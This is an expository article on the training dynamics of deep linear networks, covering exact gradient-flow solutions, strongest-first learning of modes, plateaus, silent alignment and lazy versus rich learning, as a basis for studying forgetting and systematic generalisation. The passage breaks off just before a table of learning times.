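# What deep linear networks explain about continual learning and systematic generalisation

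## Deep linear networks and the two problems they are used to study

A deep linear network is a neural network with two or more layers of weights and no activation function, the nonlinear step that ordinary networks apply between layers. A single matrix can compute anything that such a network can, so it has little practical use. Researchers study how it learns because its weights follow a nonlinear path during training that resembles the training of ordinary networks in several respects, and mathematicians can often write down that path exactly. Researchers have used deep linear networks to study two old problems: why a network that learns a new task tends to forget the previous one, and when a network can handle a new combination of things it was trained on only in other combinations.

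### Layers, activations and what is left without them

A neural network turns one list of numbers, the input x, into another, the output ŷ. Its units each hold one number, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between units. In a two-layer network a first matrix of weights, W₁, multiplies the input and gives the values of a middle row of units, the hidden units. An activation function f then changes each hidden value on its own, and a second matrix, W₂, turns the result into the output:

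h = f(W₁x), ŷ = W₂h

One common activation, the sigmoid, squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Another, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. (Papers differ in how they count. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, call this a three-layer network, because they count the rows of units and not the weight matrices between them.)

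Without f, the output is ŷ = W₂W₁x, and the product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, as it would be for any number of linear layers. If each layer has one unit, with weights 3 and 2, the output is 6x, which a one-layer network with weight 6 also computes. With a ReLU between the layers, the output is 6x for positive x and zero for negative x, which no single weight can reproduce.

However, as Fukumizu (1998) spelled out in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, if the hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the rank of the product W₂W₁ cannot exceed the number of hidden units. A single matrix can therefore represent every linear map that the deep network can, as well as some that it cannot.

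### Why learning stays nonlinear

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, which here is usually the squared error. This is the sum of the squared differences between output and target, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. As the steps become vanishingly small, gradient descent becomes a differential equation called gradient flow. Its time constant τ sets the pace of learning, and halving the learning rate doubles τ.

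The smallest deep linear network has one unit in each layer, so that ŷ = w₂w₁x. Give it a single example with input 1 and target s, and take half the squared error as the loss. Gradient flow is then

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₂w₁)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₂w₁)

The bracketed term is the remaining error. Each layer's update is that error multiplied by the *other* layer's current weight. In a one-layer network, the update depends only on the error, so its equation, τ dw/dt = s − w, is linear.

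The two-layer network learns slowly at first and faster midway through training. Suppose the target is 2 and each step is a tenth of the right-hand side. A one-layer network that starts at w = 0.01 has an error of 1.99, and its first step adds 0.199 to the output. A two-layer network with both weights at 0.1 starts with the same output and error, but each weight gains only 0.0199, so the output rises from 0.01 to about 0.014. When both weights have reached 1, the error has halved, but the next step raises the output from 1 to 1.21, about twice the one-layer network's gain from the same point.

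The loss also has a different shape from that of the one-layer network, which is a bowl with a single minimum. The weight pairs (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both give the correct output of 2. At (0, 0), halfway between them, the output is 0 and the error is as large as at the start. Both right-hand sides are zero there, so a network placed exactly at that point would never learn. The loss is flat at this saddle point, but it falls in some directions away from it and rises in others.

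For full weight matrices Saxe and colleagues derived the same pair of equations in matrix form:

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)W₁ᵀ

The superscript T denotes the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Again, each layer's update contains the other layer's weights. The updates depend on the data only through the averages in two matrices, Σʸˣ and Σˣ, so two datasets with the same averages produce the same course of learning.

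### What the data contribute

Σʸˣ is the input-output correlation matrix, the product of target and input averaged over the data. It has a row for every output and a column for every input, and it contains what the network must learn for the task. Σˣ is the product of the input with itself, averaged in the same way, and describes how the inputs vary together.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a small example with four living things and a few properties. The version below adds two rows, Grow and Roots, to make the arithmetic simpler.

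| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network receives the name of an item and must produce its column of properties. Each item has its own input unit, which has the value 2 when that item is shown and 0 otherwise. Each unit is on for one example in four, so its average square is 4/4 = 1, and no two units are ever on together. Σˣ is therefore the identity matrix. Such inputs are called whitened, meaning that they have the same variance in every direction, where variance is the average square without subtracting the mean. The inputs would not be whitened if canaries appeared far more often than oaks. Raw photographs are not whitened either, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but whitening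 is a common way to prepare data.

With this coding Σʸˣ is exactly half the table. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation of linear algebra, splits it into modes. A mode consists of an input pattern v, an output pattern u and a strength s that links them, and the matrix is the sum of all the terms s·u·vᵀ. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns. This table has four modes:

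| Input pattern | Output pattern | Strength s |
|---|---|---|
| All four items alike | Grow most, Move and Roots half as much, the rest a quarter | 1.32 |
| Animals against plants | Move against Roots; at half weight, Fly and Swim against Bark and Petals | 0.87 |
| Canary against salmon | Fly against Swim | 0.50 |
| Oak against rose | Bark against Petals | 0.50 |

The value of any single fact is the sum of the contributions from each mode. For the canary's ability to fly, the mode common to all items contributes 0.25, the mode separating animals from plants contributes 0.25, and the mode separating the canary from the salmon contributes 0.5, for a total of 1. For the salmon, the last contribution is −0.5, so the total is 0. With only the two broad modes, the value would be 0.5 for both animals.

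Three symbols recur in the theory. For each mode, s is its strength in the data, d is the variance of its input pattern, and a(t) is how much of the mode the network's product W₂W₁ contains at time t. When the inputs are whitened, d equals 1 for every mode. Most of the exact solutions are formulas for a(t), in which the speed of a mode's growth depends on s.

### Losing the old task, and failing at the new combination

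McCloskey and Cohen reported in 1989 that a neural network forgot how to add one when it learned to add two, which a child would not do. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained the network on 17 sums containing a one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on 17 sums containing a two. Within five learning trials on the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got every old sum wrong. The two sets of sums do not contradict each other. According to the diagnosis French reports, the network forgot because it used a single set of weights for both.

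Continual learning is learning tasks one after another, and forgetting is the rise in error on an earlier task caused by training on a later one. Forgetting is usually called catastrophic when it is sudden and close to total. How severe it appears depends partly on how it is measured. McCloskey and Cohen counted right and wrong answers, but Hetherington and Seidenberg later showed that a network that fails such a test can often relearn the old material very quickly, so some of it must still be in the weights. French adds that this is not always the case.

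Forgetting persists in newer architectures. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing their digits, sorting the digits and adding modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. Mixing in examples of the old tasks that the model itself had generated eliminated the forgetting. In other experiments, though, models already trained close to capacity could not learn new material without forgetting some of the old.

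The gradient flow equations show the basic cause of forgetting. Each task has its own Σʸˣ and Σˣ. When the second task's data replace the first's, only the second task's matrices remain in the equations, and no term keeps the weights suited to the first task. It takes more analysis to find how much the network forgets and which properties of the tasks and hidden units determine the amount.

The other problem is systematic generalisation, which means handling new combinations correctly by reusing parts learned from other combinations. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" very likely understands "brown cat", even on first hearing. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) takes this example from Szabó (2012) and distinguishes systematic generalisation from compositionality. A dataset or an architecture is compositional if it consists of parts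 that fit together in different ways. A network is systematic only if it uses that structure, and a network built out of parts may not.

Whether a linear network generalises to new combinations of familiar words can depend on which solution it learns. Suppose the input has one unit per word, the output gives the colour and the animal, and the training phrases are "brown dog", "black cat" and "black dog". As lists of numbers, "brown cat" equals "brown dog" plus "black cat" minus "black dog", so a linear network that is right about the training phrases must also be right about "brown cat". This is no longer guaranteed if the input also has a unit for each whole phrase. The network can still fit the training phrases through the word units and get "brown cat" right, but it can also fit them perfectly through their phrase units alone. It then fails on "brown cat", because that phrase's unit was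 never trained. Jarvis and colleagues built their theory on datasets with this ambiguity to study which solution, or what mixture of the two, gradient descent reaches.

Ordinary networks often fail such tests. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites examples going back to 1998. In one, networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it appeared as the object. These failures are puzzling because the same paper finds consistent evidence that networks represent information in separable parts. One explanation it offers is that networks may form such representations only for combinations they saw in training. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested image generators on pairings, such as a colour with a shape, that were missing from their training data. When the number of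 training images was fixed, a wider variety of pairings helped more than additional examples of the same ones.

### Where the model came from and what it is for

Linear units had a poor reputation in the 1980s because linear networks compute only linear functions and their layers "can always be collapsed". Baldi and Hornik (1989) repeated both complaints in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* but studied linear networks anyway. Simulations of nonlinear networks had suggested that gradient descent seldom got stuck in bad solutions, and nobody had a mathematical result to explain why. Baldi and Hornik proved that the loss of a linear network with one hidden layer has no false minima. Every point where the gradient vanishes is either a best solution or a saddle point like the one at (0, 0) above.

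That result described the loss landscape but not the path a network takes across it during training. In 1998, Fukumizu solved for that path exactly, assuming that the starting weights of the two layers match in a particular way, now called balanced. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) dates the study of these dynamics to Fukumizu's paper. Fukumizu wanted to know whether networks with more hidden units than they need perform best on new data partway through training and worse later. Experiments on sigmoid networks had suggested that they do, but slow convergence and local minima made the results hard to interpret, so Fukumizu used a linear network to get a clearer answer.

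Saxe and colleagues started the modern line of work with a 2013 paper. They solved the equations mode by mode and compared the resulting curves with a simulation of a network with a nonlinear activation. The two matched reasonably well, but they warned that the match probably depended on the problem. Five years later, the same three researchers used the solutions to model how children learn to tell animals from plants and birds from fish.

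Saxe (2025), in the lecture *Models of representation learning dynamics*, calls the deep linear network a surrogate model, meaning one that is simpler than a real network but keeps enough of its key features to be worth solving. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, list the features it keeps, including a loss with many saddle points, more weights than the task requires and nonlinear training dynamics. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare the model to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly to learn what to look for in messier systems.

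A linear network cannot represent most of the functions that people train networks to compute, so a theorem about how it forgets is only a hypothesis about a ReLU network or a language model until someone tests it on those networks. Some solvable models are nonlinear in the data, but according to Simon and colleagues, each captures only part of the full behaviour and no common framework joins them. Gated deep linear networks, which switch linear parts on or off for each input, are one attempt to recover some of the missing nonlinearity while keeping equations that can sometimes be solved.

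## How the strength of a pattern sets when it is learned

A two-layer linear network that starts with very small weights learns the modes of its task one after another, beginning with the strongest. The time it takes to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the mode's strength, so a mode half as strong takes about twice as long. A network with a single layer of weights learns every mode at the same pace if its inputs are whitened. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues explained this difference by reducing the gradient flow equations to one short equation for each mode.

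### One equation for each mode

The equations for W₁ and W₂ generally couple all the weights, but they separate into modes under two conditions. First, the input patterns v must also be the directions in which the inputs vary independently of one another, each with its own variance d. Whitened inputs always satisfy this condition. Second, the starting weights must be aligned with the data, meaning that each input pattern activates its own pattern of hidden units, at right angles to those of the other modes, and that this hidden pattern drives only the matching output pattern u.

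An aligned network behaves like a set of one-unit chains side by side, one for each mode. Write w₁ for the strength of a mode's connection from the input to the hidden layer, and w₂ for its connection from there to the output. The matrix equations then become

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − d w₂w₁)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − d w₂w₁)

These are the equations of the one-unit network, with the mode's strength s in place of the target and an extra factor d. Neither equation contains a term from another mode, so the modes do not affect one another and the weights stay aligned.

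Multiplying the first equation by 2w₁ and the second by 2w₂ makes their right-hand sides identical. The squares w₁² and w₂² therefore grow at the same rate, so the weight imbalance, λ = w₂² − w₁², stays constant throughout training. In a balanced network λ is zero, so the two weights always have the same size.

The output depends on the product a = w₂w₁, which is the amount of the mode that the network has learned. By the product rule of calculus,

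τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − d a)

When the weights are balanced and have the same sign, w₁² and w₂² both equal a, which leaves

τ da/dt = 2a(s − d a)

The factor s − d a is the error that remains in the mode. The factor 2a comes from the two layers, each of which scales the other's updates. Growth is slow at first because a is small, slow at the end because the error is small, and fastest when the network has learned half the mode. Starting from a₀, the path is an S-shaped curve:

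a(t) = (s/d) / [1 + (s/(d a₀) − 1) e^(−2st/τ)]

It levels off at s/d, the value that ordinary least-squares regression would give. The mode reaches half of that value at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/(d a₀) − 1)

### Timing with one layer and with two

With d = 1, τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 2 reaches half its final value at time ln(1999)/4, or about 1.9, and a mode of strength 0.5 does so at ln(499), or about 6.2. At time 3.05 the network has learned 99% of the strong mode and only 4% of the weak one. Although the strong mode is four times as strong, the weak one takes only a little over three times as long to reach half its final value, because the strong mode has to grow from the same starting value to a higher final value.

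For a network with one layer of weights, the equation for each mode is

τ da/dt = s − d a

and its solution is a(t) = s/d − (s/d − a₀)e^(−dt/τ). The strength s has gone from the exponent. A mode that is four times as strong grows four times as fast, but it also has four times as far to go, and the two effects cancel. From a small start, any mode reaches half its final value at about (τ/d) ln 2, which is 0.69 for both modes here.

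The variance d can reverse the order in which modes are learned. The last row below adds a mode whose input pattern varies a lot but is only weakly correlated with the output.

| Mode | Final value | Half-time, two layers | Half-time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2, d = 1 | 2 | 1.90 | 0.69 |
| s = 0.5, d = 1 | 0.5 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| s = 0.5, d = 4 | 0.125 | 4.82 | 0.17 |

The one-layer network learns the high-variance mode first, while the two-layer network learns the mode with s = 2 first. In the two-layer network, d affects a mode's final value but not its initial exponential growth rate. This network learns the third mode before the second only because the third has a lower final value.

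This difference matters when training stops early. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of networks in which each network learns for a limited time from the outputs of the one before. Over ten generations, the two-layer networks dropped the weakest kind of mode and kept the stronger ones. The one-layer networks lost part of every mode and removed none of them cleanly.

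### Plateaus, sudden drops and more layers

The same curves explain why the loss of a deep network often stays flat for a long time and then falls abruptly. If the inputs are whitened and the loss is half the squared error, each mode adds ½(s − a)² to the loss. For the modes with strengths 2 and 0.5, the total starts at 2.12 and is still 2.02 at time 1. It drops to 0.12 by time 3 because the network has nearly finished learning the strong mode. The loss then barely changes, reaching 0.10 at time 4, until the network learns the weak mode and the rest of the loss disappears.

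On each plateau, the network is close to a saddle point. The modes it has already learned have no error left to change their weights, and the remaining modes have almost no weight in either layer, so nearly every term in the gradient flow equations is close to zero. However, the remaining modes are still growing exponentially, at a rate of 2s/τ. Eventually the strongest of them becomes large enough to affect the loss. The network leaves the saddle point as it learns that mode, which raises the rank of W₂W₁ by one, and then approaches the next saddle point.

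Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus without slowing the drops. The rise from 10% to 90% of a mode's final value takes about 2.2τ/s, or 1.1 for the strong mode, whatever the value of a₀. Cutting a₀ from one thousandth to one millionth delays the strong mode's half-time from 1.9 to 3.6 and the weak mode's from 6.2 to 13.1. In their 2018 paper on semantic development, Saxe and colleagues proved that the rise's share of the total training time shrinks to zero as the starting weights do. This does not happen in a one-layer network, because learning begins at full speed.

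With more layers, the contrast between slow and fast phases becomes greater. For L layers of weights that start out equal, and whitened inputs, the 2013 paper gives

τ da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − a)

Setting L to 1 or 2 gives the equations above. For a mode with s = 2 and a = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 2 with one layer, 0.004 with two and 0.0006 with three. When a reaches 1, the right-hand side is 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

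How much longer a deeper linear network takes to train depends on how the starting weights change with depth. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with between 2 and 99 layers of weights on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They tuned the learning rate for each depth and gave every mode the same starting strength of 0.001, measured from input to output. The number of training steps levelled off as the networks became deeper. If each layer instead starts with small random weights, the product of the layers shrinks with every layer added and, according to Saxe's 2025 lecture, the training delay grows exponentially with depth.

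For a fixed starting strength, adding layers increases the separation between modes only up to a point, because the factor L eventually outweighs the smaller power of a. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that the separation is greatest at about 15 layers when the starting strength is 0.001.

### Why broad categories come first

Developmental psychologists have found that children generally learn broad distinctions, such as the one between animals and plants, before finer ones. Long periods with little change can end in a rapid reorganisation of what a child knows. Children also hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, for instance that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues (2018) argued that a deep linear network shows all three patterns because broad distinctions are stronger modes.

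The table of four living things illustrates this. With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the mode common to all items reaches half strength at time 2.7, the one that separates animals from plants at 3.9, and the two that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose at 6.2. Between these times, the network makes mistakes that are not in its training data. The value of "salmon can fly" rises from nearly 0 to about 0.36 at time 4.7, because the two broad modes grow first, and returns to 0 once the canary–salmon mode has cancelled them. The total loss falls the whole time, because the broad modes improve more facts than they worsen. In a one-layer network the contributions grow together and cancel throughout, so this error never appears.

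To show that the order also holds beyond a small hand-made table, Saxe and colleagues generated data from a tree. Each property starts at the root as +1 or −1 with equal probability and passes down the branches, with a small chance of changing sign on each one. The values at the tips are the values for the items. When this is repeated for many properties, items with a more recent common ancestor have more in common. The input patterns of the dataset's modes correspond to the splits in the tree, and broader splits have larger s. For a tree with eight items, two branches at each split and a one-in-ten chance of a sign change, the split at the top is about twice as strong as the split between two neighbouring items, so the network learns it in roughly half the time.

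Generalisation also narrows as training proceeds. Suppose someone teaches the network a new property of the oak by adjusting only the weights from the hidden units to that property. Other items then receive the property to the extent that their hidden activity resembles the oak's. If this is done when the network has learned only the mode common to all four items, they all receive the property fully. If it is done once the network has also learned to separate animals from plants, the rose still receives it fully, but the canary's value is 0.21. At the end of training, the values are 0.37 for the rose and 0.14 for the canary. Children's guesses about which things share a new property also tend to become more specific with age.

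The match with children is qualitative, covering the order in which distinctions are learned and the shape of the learning curves but not the ages at which children learn particular things. The paper compares the linear network most directly with a nonlinear network that Rogers and McClelland simulated in 2004, whose hidden activity branches in much the same way. More recently, Jarvis and colleagues extended the account to language, applying it to children who learn "nicest" and then say "goodest".

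Some evidence appears to conflict with a broad-to-fine order. Adults name things faster at an intermediate level, such as "bird", than at a broader or narrower one, and people in experiments with artificial categories often learn the intermediate level first. With data from the tree, the theory always predicts that the broadest level is learned first. Saxe and colleagues found other datasets in which the intermediate level has the largest s, because items from different intermediate categories are actively dissimilar, so the theory allows either order, depending on the data. The strengths in the paper come from artificial datasets, not from a record of what children see and hear. The paper therefore shows how a broad-to-fine order could arise, but not whether children's experience has the strengths that order requires.

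### The assumptions behind the equation

With squared error, the remaining error, s − d a, is a linear function of what the network has learned, so the data affect learning only through Σʸˣ and Σˣ. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient is not linear in the output. The two matrices are then not enough to determine the course of learning, and the S-shaped formula does not follow.

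Steps must be small compared with the time the strongest mode takes to grow. In a two-layer network with whitened inputs, near the end of learning a mode of strength s, a step size above 1/s overshoots the solution by more than the original error. The strongest mode therefore limits the step size, while the weakest determines how long training takes, so a task with strengths ranging from 100 to 1 needs many very small steps.

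The equation also assumes that each step averages over all the data. In practice, networks usually learn from small random batches, which adds noise to each step. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, trained a six-layer linear network this way on a task with five modes. The network still learned the modes in order of strength, with clear plateaus, but took longer to learn each one. The noise in each mode was greatest while the network was learning that mode.

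Changing the update rule disrupts the strongest-first order much more than noise does. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 language model with Muon, a recent method that rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all the update's own modes have about the same size. In a simplified version of Muon, each layer's weight for a mode grows at a constant speed that does not depend on s. The weight has to reach √s, which takes time proportional to √s, so the weak modes finish first. The plateaus also disappear, because the network no longer passes near the saddle points. Learning the strongest pattern first therefore comes from combining gradient descent with depth, not from depth alone.

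Dragutinović and colleagues then looked for the same contrast in a nonlinear image classifier trained with cross-entropy. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also revealed the correct label. Under ordinary gradient descent with random batches, the classifier relied on the digit alone for much longer than under Muon. Making the pixel brighter eventually reversed which method did better on images without the pixel, as expected if the pixel had become the stronger pattern. The evidence is only suggestive, because they could not directly measure the strength of either feature and had to assume plausible curves for both.

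Without alignment, the modes no longer evolve separately. If the inputs vary along directions other than the task's input patterns, Σˣ mixes the modes throughout training. If only the starting weights are misaligned, the modes compete for the same hidden units until they separate into different patterns. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues (2013) found that this competition delays learning but that the formula remains a reasonable approximation when the weights start small and random. Corlouer and colleagues (2026) also found that their results held qualitatively without exact alignment or balance.

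The last assumption is that the weights start small and balanced between the layers. With a slight imbalance, the time to learn a mode is still roughly proportional to 1/s. Large starting weights, or a large imbalance between the layers, can remove the plateau and with it most of the ordering by strength. A network that has already learned one task starts the next with weights that are neither small nor aligned, so this form of the equation describes how the network learns its first task but cannot predict what it will forget.

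## How starting weights change the course of learning

A network starts its second task with the weights it learned on the first. Predicting how it learns the second task therefore requires a solution that holds for starting weights of many sizes and directions. If the layers are balanced and the inputs are whitened, each mode of the first task leaves a weight of size √s in both layers.

*Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact solution for two-layer networks by extending Fukumizu's 1998 result. The two layers must still be balanced, but the starting weights can be large and can come from an earlier task. Using the final weights from each task as the starting weights for the next gives exact learning curves for a sequence of tasks.

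### Following products of weights

The solution tracks products of the weights, not the weights themselves. Placing W₁ᵀ on top of W₂ gives a tall matrix Q, and multiplying Q by its own transpose gives a matrix QQᵀ with four blocks:

| Block | Position | Content |
|---|---|---|
| W₂W₁ | Lower left | The map from input to output |
| W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ | Upper right | The same map, transposed |
| W₁ᵀW₁ | Upper left | How much the hidden activity for each pair of inputs overlaps |
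| W₂W₂ᵀ | Lower right | How much the output weights for each pair of outputs overlap |

With the four living things, for instance, the upper-left block of QQᵀ records how similar the hidden activity is for the oak and the rose. Rotating the hidden activity, together with the weights that read it out, leaves every block unchanged, so the solution does not determine what each hidden unit does or whether a single unit carries a feature alone.

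The two diagonal blocks also determine the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small gradient step on one input, x′, changes the output for another, x. For a network with one output it is

K(x, x′) = xᵀW₁ᵀW₁x′ + |W₂|² xᵀx′

where |W₂|² is the sum of the squared output weights. The first term is the effect of updating W₂, and the second is the effect of updating W₁. With several outputs, W₂W₂ᵀ takes the place of |W₂|².

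When the inputs are whitened and the layers are balanced, which for full matrices means that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, the gradient flow equations become

τ d(QQᵀ)/dt = F QQᵀ + QQᵀ F − (QQᵀ)²

The matrix F depends only on the task, with Σʸˣ in its lower-left block, the transpose of Σʸˣ in its upper-right block and zeros elsewhere. The equation for QQᵀ is a matrix Riccati equation, in which the unknown appears at most squared. The first two terms make QQᵀ grow exponentially along the task's modes, and the squared term stops the growth. For a single aligned mode, the lower-left entry gives τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), as before.

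The equation needs balance because the rate of change of W₁ᵀW₁ contains the product W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ twice. Balance turns one copy into (W₁ᵀW₁)², and the sum of the two is exactly the upper-left block of (QQᵀ)². No other combination of weights remains, so the equation has an explicit solution:

QQᵀ(t) = e^(Ft/τ) Q₀ [I + ½ Q₀ᵀ(e^(Ft/τ) F⁻¹ e^(Ft/τ) − F⁻¹) Q₀]⁻¹ Q₀ᵀ e^(Ft/τ)

Here Q₀ contains the starting weights and I is the identity matrix. This form of the solution requires as many outputs as inputs, and its growing exponentials cause large numerical errors.

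The first main theorem of Braun and colleagues removes both problems. It gives QQᵀ at any time in terms of the modes of the starting map, the modes of the task and exponentials that decay. It makes four assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened.
- The starting weights are balanced.
- The task and the starting map both have full rank, so the hidden layer is not a bottleneck.
- The matrix UᵀŨ + VᵀṼ is invertible, where U and V contain the output and input patterns of the starting map, and Ũ and Ṽ contain those of the task.

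Their second theorem states that the map W₂W₁ of such a network reaches the best solution, W₁ᵀW₁ becomes the sum of s·v·vᵀ over the task's modes, and W₂W₂ᵀ becomes the sum of s·u·uᵀ. None of these results depends on the starting weights, so two networks that come to a task from different earlier tasks end with the same map and the same similarities between hidden activities. How much they forget therefore depends only on the tasks.

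The fourth assumption rules out exact reversals. Suppose a network has learned the table of living things and must then learn that salmon fly and canaries swim. Only the mode that separates the two animals changes, and its output pattern reverses. In that mode w₁ and w₂ stay equal, so their product cannot become negative. Both shrink towards zero, and the network stalls at a saddle point where its outputs for flying and swimming are 0.5 for both animals. In simulations, small numerical errors eventually push the network off the saddle point, but learning is extremely slow near it. A one-layer network learns the reversal without this delay.

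### Silent alignment

The one-mode formula still works when the starting weights are small and random, because they align with the task before the output changes much. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan called this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021).

While the output is close to zero, the remaining error is simply Σʸˣ. For one mode, let p = W₁v be the hidden pattern that the input pattern activates, and let q = W₂ᵀu be the hidden pattern that drives the output pattern. Then

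τ dp/dt ≈ s q, τ dq/dt ≈ s p

The sum of p and q grows like e^(st/τ) while their difference shrinks at the same rate, so the two patterns soon align. Suppose τ = 1, s = 2 and the network starts with a strength of 0.001 in the mode. By time 1, the mode's weights have grown about sevenfold, but the network has learned less than 3% of the mode. Alignment takes about 1/s however small the starting weights are, but smaller weights delay the drop in the loss. With very small weights, the patterns therefore align well before the loss drops.

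In 2021, Atanasov and colleagues also observed this early alignment in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The neural tangent kernel aligned with the correct labels by about time 50, and the loss began to fall at about time 300. Without whitening, the effect was weaker because the kernel kept changing direction while the loss fell.

In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated what a single gradient step does in an infinitely wide network with one output. In every layer, the step adds one term, pointing towards the target, to the similarities between hidden activities. The term's size is proportional to the square of the learning rate and to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, where ℓ is the layer's number. This expression equals 1 for the first hidden layer, 5 for the second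 and 14 for the third.

Whether the new features improve predictions depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin tested them with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the features cannot beat well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs. They help when the inputs vary strongly along one direction that also predicts the target. With one training example for every five input dimensions and very strong variation along that direction, the features provably have an advantage once the signal along it exceeds one sixteenth of the noise variance. Silent alignment is therefore clearest for whitened inputs, where the features from the first step help little or not at all. The calculation does not cover later steps, which could add more benefit.

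### Couplings that rise and then disappear

If the hidden patterns of two modes overlap, the first mode's input pattern partly activates the second mode's output pattern. Braun and colleagues studied this wrong coupling in a network with two modes, using the matrix

M = [a₁ b; b a₂]

in which the semicolon separates the rows. The entries a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of the two modes that the network has learned, and b is the strength of the wrong coupling. In this example, p and q coincide for each mode from the start. If S is the diagonal matrix of the two strengths, the exact solution is

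M(t) = [e^(−St/τ) M(0)⁻¹ e^(−St/τ) + (I − e^(−2St/τ)) S⁻¹]⁻¹

At the end of training b is zero, but it may rise first. The values below are for strengths of 2 and 0.5, with a₁ and a₂ starting equal and b starting half as large.

| Starting a₁ and a₂ | Starting b | Highest b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Early in training, b grows faster than the weak mode but more slowly than the strong one. With very small starting weights, the strong mode gets so far ahead that it is almost fully learned before b becomes noticeable. Training on the remaining error then brings b back down. With intermediate weights, the strong mode has less time to get ahead, so b reaches a higher peak. With large weights, b is an error that training corrects from the beginning.

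If both modes have a strength of 2, the network learns neither before the wrong coupling grows. The coupling peaks at between 0.27 and 0.28 whether a₁ and a₂ start at 0.001 or at 0.1, when the network has learned about half of each mode. Small starting weights therefore suppress wrong couplings only between modes of different strengths.

### Fast learning is not the same as lazy learning

In rich learning, hidden representations and the neural tangent kernel change to fit the task. In lazy learning, the kernel stays nearly constant, so the network learns as if its features were fixed and only their weighting could change. Researchers often associate small starting weights with slow, rich learning and large ones with fast, lazy learning. Braun and colleagues showed that these properties can come apart. In 2022 they trained networks from three kinds of starting weights on a tree of living things:

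| Starting weights | Course of learning | Final hidden similarities |
|---|---|---|
| Small and random | Slow, in steps | Match the task |
| Large and random | Fast, exponential | Do not match the task |
| Large and balanced | Fast, exponential | Match the task |

All three networks ended with the same map. The last two differ because gradient flow conserves W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ. Both terms change at the rate (W₂ᵀEW₁ᵀ + W₁EᵀW₂)/τ, where E = Σʸˣ − W₂W₁ is the remaining error. With large random starting weights, this matrix is large and irregular, and it remains in the hidden layer until the end of training. With small random weights it is too small to matter by then, and with balanced weights it is zero.

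A single mode follows τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a), so its learning speed depends on the total size of the weights, while how rich the learning is depends on how that total is divided between the layers.

### When one layer starts larger than the other

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extends the exact solution to unbalanced layers. The solution requires that W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI, so the imbalance is the same in every direction of the hidden layer. The Riccati equation keeps its form, but the diagonal blocks of F change from zero to −(λ/2)I at the upper left and (λ/2)I at the lower right. The inputs must still be whitened, and the hidden layer must have as many units as the smaller of the input and output layers.

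The effect on speed follows from the one-mode equation. Since w₂² − w₁² = λ and w₁w₂ = a, the sum w₁² + w₂² equals √(λ² + 4a²), which gives

τ da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) (s − a)

With λ = 0 this is the balanced equation. When |λ| is much larger than a, it is approximately τ da/dt = |λ|(s − a), the equation of a one-layer network running |λ| times as fast. The delay before learning disappears, and so does the ordering by strength. The times below are for τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001:

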